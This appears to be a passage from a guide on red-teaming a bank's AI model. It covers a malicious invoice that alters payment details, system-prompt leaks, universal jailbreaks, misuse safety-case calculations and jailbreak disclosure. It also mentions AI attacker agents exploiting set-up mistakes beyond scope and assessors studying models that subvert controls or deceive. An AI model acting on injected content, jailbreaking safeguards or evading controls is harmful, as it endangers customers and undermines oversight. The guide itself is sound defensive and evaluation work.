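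The team can use both white-box and black-box access in Test 7, because the bank trained the upload classifier itself. Suppose a white-box attack changes the label on 70 of the 100 invoices without fooling the clerks. The team then runs the black-box search to see how many of those 70 labels an outsider could also change. The search takes a few hours with the upload limit switched off in the test copy, but a customer limited to 20 files a day would need 50 days to send 1,000 queries. If the white-box attack changes only two labels, an outsider will probably do no better, though the team should still try a label-only search in case the classifier's scores are too flat for gradients to be useful.

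### What to ask the supplier

The bank rents its language model and can't see the parameters. It can still test how the whole assistant behaves, but it depends on the supplier for much of the rest of the assessment.

| Subject | What the bank can test | What it has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and hijacking | The assistant with the bank's own prompt, filters and tools | Test results for the exact model version, with the number of attempts, the judge and the testers' access |
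| The supplier's safeguards | Whether a request gets an answer | Which filters cover the bank's traffic, and which of them blocked a given request |
| Customers' data | Whether the assistant reveals it in a chat | How long the supplier keeps uploads, who can read them, and whether it trains on them |
| Changes to the model | Behaviour during the test | Notice of a new version, and time to test it |
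| Training | Very little | Where the data came from, and what weaknesses the supplier already knows about |

The answers also save the bank work. If the supplier has tested thoroughly for chemical weapons advice, the bank can spend its time on false mortgage offers, which the supplier has probably never tested. Casper and colleagues make the same point about auditors, who can choose complementary tests if they know what the developer has already done.

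A supplier is unlikely to let a single bank inspect its model, but it could give an independent auditor access without handing over the parameters. Casper and colleagues describe three safeguards: an interface through which auditors can run white-box tests but not copy the model, a secure room on the supplier's premises, and legal duties of confidentiality like those in financial auditing. They cite the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. The bank can ask the supplier whether any outside auditor has had such access and whether the bank may read the findings.

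If the supplier refuses to answer, the bank should plan for the worse possibility. For example, if it can't find out whether the supplier keeps uploaded payslips, it should assume that copies exist outside its control.

### Running the tests without causing an incident

Before the first test, the bank and the red team sign *rules of engagement*. Sinha and colleagues recommend that these set out the scope, the threat model, the limits on what testers may do and how they will report their findings. The bank gives the testers legal protection, and they agree to stay within the limits. The bank also needs written permission from its supplier, because the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect well-meaning security researchers. Tests 2 to 6 involve 5,200 hostile attempts, and a supplier that didn't expect them might close the account.

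The team works on a copy of the assistant with the same model version, prompt, filters and permissions, but with fictional customers. Any difference between the copy and the real product makes the results less reliable. For instance, if the supplier exempts the test account from bans, the tests measure the supplier's filters but not the chance that it would have banned a real attacker. The copy still uses the supplier's live model, so it isolates only the bank's side.

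If the bank uses AI agents as attackers, it also has to contain them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, and covers agents that take significant actions without being told to. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, running them on infrastructure that the tester uses once and discards, and allowing connections only to approved addresses. Testers should also be able to stop an agent quickly.

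The agencies expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and they advise using AI attackers only where straying outside the permitted scope couldn't harm critical systems. The bank's test copy should therefore have no connection to the live payment system, and its only working key should be the one for the supplier's model, which should have a low spending limit.

### Ranking, fixing and retesting

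Suppose the tests produce these results:

| Priority | Finding | Successes | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The look-up tool returns data from former joint accounts | 4 of 200 | 4 |
| 2 | An invoice changes the payment details in the assistant's answer | 90 of 1,000, covering 4 of 10 goals | 3 |
| 3 | The assistant makes a false promise | 60 of 500, covering 21 of 50 goals | 3 |
| 4 | A payment reference changes the balance that the assistant reports | 15 of 500, covering 2 of 5 goals | 3 |
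| 5 | The assistant reveals parts of its system prompt | 120 of 200 | 1 |

Ranking by success rate would almost reverse the list. The system prompt leaks in 60% of attempts, but it contains no secrets if the bank followed the earlier advice. The look-up tool failed in only 2% of attempts. Ten of the 200 requests concerned joint accounts, and in four of those the customer asked about an account they no longer shared. The tool failed on all four and on no others. The flaw is systematic, so the tool would hand over those records every time, and the failure rate is low only because the team included so few such requests.

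Findings 2 to 4 have the same level of harm, so the bank has to rank them by considering how each attack would happen in practice. The invoice comes before the false promise, despite its lower success rate, because a customer may send money to a criminal and not get it back. A false promise may cost the bank money, but its staff can correct the mistake. The payment reference comes last because a false balance is easy to check in the app.

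The bank can fix the look-up tool's code. It then reruns all 200 requests and adds new ones for similar cases, such as closed accounts and accounts that passed to an heir. One error in how the tool handles past ownership suggests there may be others.

The invoice problem has no complete fix because the assistant has to read the document to answer the question. The bank can add a filter, choose a more robust model, or show the original payment details next to the answer. It can also stop the assistant from answering questions about payment details, which removes the risk but also removes a useful feature.

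To retest the invoice problem, the team needs to rerun the 90 attacks that worked, write new attacks aimed at the repaired assistant, and repeat the 1,000 ordinary questions. If all 90 old attacks fail but new ones still succeed 8% of the time, the bank has blocked some familiar wording and left the weakness almost unchanged. If wrongful refusals rise from 10 to 150 in the 1,000 ordinary questions, the repair may harm customers more than the attack would have.

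Even a successful retest is valid only for a limited time, because the bank's supplier can change the model and attackers can invent a technique that wasn't among the ten in the plan. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updates.

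## How should the results be used, repeated and disclosed?

The bank now has a ranked list of findings, some fixed and some not, and must decide whether to launch. The test results alone are not enough to decide this, because whether a 9% success rate for malicious invoices is tolerable depends on how many such invoices arrive and how much each success costs.

### From findings to a decision

In AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends that developers follow five steps:

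1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must withstand, and what the developer is assuming.
2. Plan the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful output, some keep attackers from getting access at all, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Document the evidence, such as red-team results and tests on fixed datasets, and have outsiders produce or check part of it.
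4. Plan when and how to reassess the safeguards after release.
5. Judge whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

The bank should write its requirements before testing, as it did with its success rules. One requirement might be that no outsider can get another customer's records. The flaw in the look-up tool breaks that requirement, so the bank can't launch until it fixes the tool.

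Another launch requirement might be that malicious invoices cost customers less than $50,000 a year in total. Suppose customers upload 200 such invoices a year, 9% of them change the payment details in the answer, one affected customer in five pays without checking, and the average loss is $3,000. The expected loss is 200 × 0.09 × 0.2 × $3,000 = $10,800, so the bank can launch. With 2,000 invoices, the expected loss would be $108,000, and the bank couldn't launch. The red team measured only the 9%, which may be too low because criminals will reuse whichever technique works best.

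### A model of misuse

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm.

The developer starts by measuring how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need to know. Testers then try to get the assistant to answer them, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same assistant without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Banning testers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer leaves the accounts open. A separate team measures how long an attacker would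 need to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time. Testers own no shares in the company and earn more if they succeed.

The next step turns effort into expected harm. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from each success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The expected damage per year is

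*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for a world without it. The difference is the *uplift*, the damage that the assistant adds.

In this model, safeguards work only by causing delay. An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days, then

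*p*(with safeguards, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(without safeguards, at time *r*/*Q*)

The numbers in this example are invented. There are 100 attempts a year, and each success causes $10 million of damage. Attackers make five requests per eight-hour day, and the red team finds that evasion adds 3.2 hours to each request. Five requests then take 16 extra hours, or two more working days, so the attackers' work takes three times as long.

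| Days the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | Success without the assistant | Success with the assistant, no safeguards | Success with the assistant and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 | 30 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 270 | 10 | 4% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

With safeguards, an attacker makes as much progress in 90 days as they would in 30 days without them, so the chance of success falls from 5% to 1%. The safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks the assistant adds each year from 3.4 to 0.1, and the resulting damage from $34 million to $1 million. If the developer has set its threshold at $5 million, it can release the assistant only with the safeguards.

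The developer also commits to testing before release, continuing to test afterwards, and acting within a month if the estimated risk is heading over the threshold, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. To check that a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. The risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to complete their plans. Both figures are only examples, since Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and the three months depend on the simulation's inputs.

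### The weakest assumptions

The example assumes that attackers have to evade the safeguards again for every request. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, which an attacker finds once and then uses for every request. AISI's expert needed about seven hours to find one in a well-defended model. Even if a novice needed 70 hours, or about nine working days, an attacker with 90 days would still have 81 left. The assistant would then add about $29 million of damage a year, assuming that the chance of success rises evenly between the values in the table. Hours of expert effort are therefore a poor measure of protection against a patient attacker, unless bans and repairs keep forcing that attacker to start again. This is why Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

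A red team can't measure how many attempts there will be. With 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, the safeguarded assistant would add $10 million of damage, twice the threshold, even with the same test results. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, which is doubtful if the jailbreak is in the news.

The chances of success are hard to measure too. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-teaming usually stops once harmful content appears, so it doesn't show whether anyone could act on that content. Red teams also rarely measure what the same people could do with a search engine. The paper recommends experiments that compare people working alone, the AI working alone, and the two working together, on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. It found that existing studies by AI companies had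 too few participants, lacked control groups or used inconsistent methods. Good experiments can take months, by which time the developer may have a newer model.

Uplift also depends on which other assistants attackers can use. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable assistant with no safeguards. Attackers will use that one, and 4.1 attacks a year will succeed whether or not the first developer releases anything. The first developer's uplift falls to zero, so it could correctly report that its product adds no risk, even though the rival's release has made the world more dangerous. Uplift is a reasonable basis for one company's release decision but a poor measure of public safety.

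Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right, mainly because the model shows which guesses the decision depends on. A developer can choose cautious values, but values that are too cautious will cause alarms over products that are safe enough.

The paper acknowledges that the approach works badly for harms that need only a few requests. One invoice can cost a customer money the same day, so the bank can't take a month to respond. It needs a way to switch off answers about payment details within minutes.

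### Why results expire

After release, far more people look for weaknesses than any red team could employ, and some of them share what they find. Attackers also get better tools, so an assistant that passed red-teaming in March may fail it in June even if nobody has changed the assistant.

The bank should repeat its tests after every change to the model, prompt, filters or tools, and at fixed intervals even if nothing has changed. It also has to keep searching for new attacks, since its regression tests cover only old ones. Clymer and colleagues would let testers spend months searching, follow social media, and buy jailbreaks on black markets at prices a novice could afford.

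A *bounty programme* pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. This brings in more varied attackers than a company could hire. In Anthropic's 2025 contest, for example, one participant found a universal jailbreak. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published joint advice on such programmes. The advice distinguished bounty programmes from disclosure programmes, as Professional Security reported, and drew on the NCSC's existing guidance for software flaws.

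According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies advised developers to define clearly what counts as success, address known weaknesses before inviting the public to take part, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't alone make a model safer. They did not settle how to judge severity or how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

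A bounty programme that receives few or no reports is weak evidence of safety, since skilled people may have chosen not to take part. The programme's terms affect that choice, especially those on what participants may say afterwards.

### Reporting a flaw that nobody can patch

A researcher who finds a bug in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately, waits a few months for a repair, and then publishes. This works because a programmer can usually find the faulty code and correct it. CSET explains that the weaknesses of machine-learning models can be easy to exploit but are often harder to identify precisely, because data rather than a programmer's logic shaped the model.

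Some repairs would also remove a useful ability. During the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June, Willison (2026) quoted the argument that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the ability behind them would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for such cases, since a jailbreak can get a higher rating if nobody can fix it soon. Open-weight models are the hardest to repair, because people keep their unrepaired copies.

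Developers disagree with some researchers about how long repairs take. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report Google's view that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both can be true, since a developer may block a known technique within days and still leave a related weakness open for years. A waiting period of a few months would then be long enough to block the technique but not to fix the weakness.

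Researchers who find a flaw often have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

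OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for chemical and biological weapons require participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. The company has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it still works, but once it is fixed, the agreement mostly protects the company's reputation. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 is unpaid but more open. Anyone can submit without such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

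Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify every affected company and the relevant governments at once, and publish statistics on how long repairs take. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so the authors have a professional interest in how the system works. The clearinghouse would still be able to warn a company's competitors and grade the company's failures impartially, which the company can't do itself.

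Without waiting for a clearinghouse, the bank can publish an address for reports, promise not to sue people who stay within stated limits, and tell its supplier about any attack that might work against the supplier's other customers.

### Publishing results without publishing attacks

MLCommons had to decide how much of its jailbreak benchmark to make public. Maple and colleagues treated each decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They published overall grades and resilience gaps for each model; results by type of harm and category of attack, averaged across models; and the judge's scoring rules and error rates. They withheld the attack prompts, templates, code and detailed settings, and didn't identify which published attacks they had used.

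There are two reasons not to publish the prompts. They would help attackers, and developers could train their models on them, which would raise the models' scores without making them safer. The consortium plans to publish most of each model's results by type of harm once it can give them a meaningful margin of error, but it expects never to publish those for indiscriminate weapons.

The objection is that nobody can check a method they can't see. If the consortium had implemented an attack badly, the models would look safer than they are, and readers of the published results couldn't tell. JailbreakBench, by contrast, publishes its prompts and requires people who submit attacks to do the same.

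MLCommons reserves the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. The only review of the attack code that it has mentioned so far was by one of its own member organisations, which is better than none but isn't independent. An outside auditor who was allowed to publish criticism would resolve most of this concern. Publishing the judge's error rates has already proved useful, because it let readers work out that those rates don't fit the benchmark's results.

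The bank can follow a similar policy by publishing the types of attack tested, the success rates and the test conditions, and giving working attacks only to the supplier, any auditor and the people who need them to make repairs.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. It also requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether a person can repay a loan, to protect those systems against attacks, including inputs designed to cause mistakes.

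In the United States, the main rules come from the states. The Paypers article *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises three of them, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
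| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws sets a maximum success rate for attacks, and the reporting duties don't cover most of what red teams find. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a developer wouldn't normally have to report a jailbreak that a researcher found before anyone misused it. The Illinois audits may do more to improve red-teaming, depending on how closely auditors examine the tests behind a developer's claims.

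The state laws apply to the bank's supplier rather than to the bank. The bank still benefits because it can compare the supplier's published framework with the answers it gets to its own questions.

### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators depended heavily on the goodwill of the companies they evaluated. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

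In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

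In November, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was free to tell readers about the redactions, but they still have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see, much as they do with the MLCommons benchmark.

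OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described access under the pilot as much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but considered the assessors credible and their work valuable.

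Much of this work concerns models misbehaving on their own rather than outsiders attacking them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

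Embedded assessors could also help test defenses against outside attacks. A tester without inside access can measure how long a jailbreak takes to find, but not how reliably the company bans accounts, how quickly staff act on warnings, or whether a repair reaches every product. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on all three, and an embedded assessor could check them against the company's records.
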